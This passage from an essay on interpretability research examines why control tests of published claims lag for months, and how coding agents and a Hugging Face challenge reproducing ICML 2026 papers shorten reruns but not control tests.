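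Other results are more encouraging. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026), an agent turned each claim it selected from a paper into a target with recorded evidence. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, which appears to summarize the same work, reports that twelve runs on four papers matched all 158 targets. However, repeated runs divided the papers into different targets, and some runs matched the numbers more closely than others. Four papers are also too few to compare with RECLAIM's hundred.

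The clearest sign that agents can shorten the lag comes from Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), a public challenge to reproduce papers from ICML, another large machine-learning conference. It ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026 and offered computing credits as prizes, including $500 for the best negative result. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266. Automated judging found at least one false or contested claim in 23 per cent of the papers. Teams reached conflicting results on 242, and some refutations turned out to be wrong.

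So reruns may soon arrive within weeks, but control tests won't necessarily arrive any sooner. An agent that reran Ortu and colleagues' code would find again that the two heads suppress the false answer, but not whether they also suppress true ones, because none of the prompts contains a true statement. RECLAIM scores agents on matching the original number, so an agent that reproduces a number inflated by a flaw in the original design gets full marks. MechEvalAgent's checklist covers reruns and transfer tests but has no separate part for control tests.

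Agents can sometimes recognise a failed control. In one of the AI-generated projects, disabling the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. MechEvalAgent pointed out that this contradicted the project's conclusion, while the human expert noted only that the justification was weak. However, the project already included the comparison with random components. Abid also lists deeper problems found through the Hugging Face challenge, such as a flawed theorem and a measure distorted by padding tokens, which fill up the input to a standard length. People working with agents can evidently do more than rerun experiments, although he concludes that such work still needs human oversight.

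### Weighing the causes

The longest waits are the most useful for comparing the explanations, because a cause that is absent from them cannot be the main one.

| Missing check | Wait | Expensive hardware | Closed model | Missing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control test of the IOI circuit's score | 20 months | No | No | Partly |
| Independent check of Ortu and colleagues | 16 months | No | No | No |
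| Control test of SAE features | 15 months | No | No | No |
| Thorough control test of truth without labels | 12 months | No | No | No |
| Control test of rhyme planning in Haiku | Over 18 months | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

Closed access best explains the last row, where outsiders lack both the model and the transcoder. It cannot explain the other four rows, and neither can hardware or tools. The influence of hardware and tools is easier to see in quick checks such as Nanda's test of the Othello claim.

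Weak incentives could explain the delays in all four open-model rows. The human experts who evaluated MechEvalAgent's 30 pieces often needed more than 3.35 hours for a human-written repository. At four hours each, one person working full-time could check 100 repositories in ten weeks. Nobody seems to do this as a job, and half of the first checks in the ten-claim sample involved one researcher, Neel Nanda.

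The evidence that incentives delay checks is indirect, however. It rests mostly on ruling out other explanations, and no survey cited here asked interpretability researchers why they left a claim unchecked. Some of the fastest critics, including Roger, Godet and vgel, also had no publication to gain. They posted their objections informally within three months of the original claims, and apparently needed only an idea and an interest in the subject.

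A shortage of ideas could also produce the same long waits. Somebody has to suggest another explanation for a result before anyone can design a control test for it, as with truth without labels. Campregher and colleagues could test for general copy suppression because McDougall and colleagues had already described it in one of the same heads. Better rewards would encourage more people to look for other explanations, but would not guarantee that they find them.

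The papers accepted at the two 2026 venues can be used to distinguish these explanations, because both venues reward replication and most entrants can use open models and existing tools. If a lack of rewards was the main obstacle, the papers should include many low-compute control tests of claims that had gone unchallenged for years, at least at BlackboxNLP, which accepts older work as a target. If ideas for tests are scarcer than rewards, most of the papers will be reruns and transfer tests.
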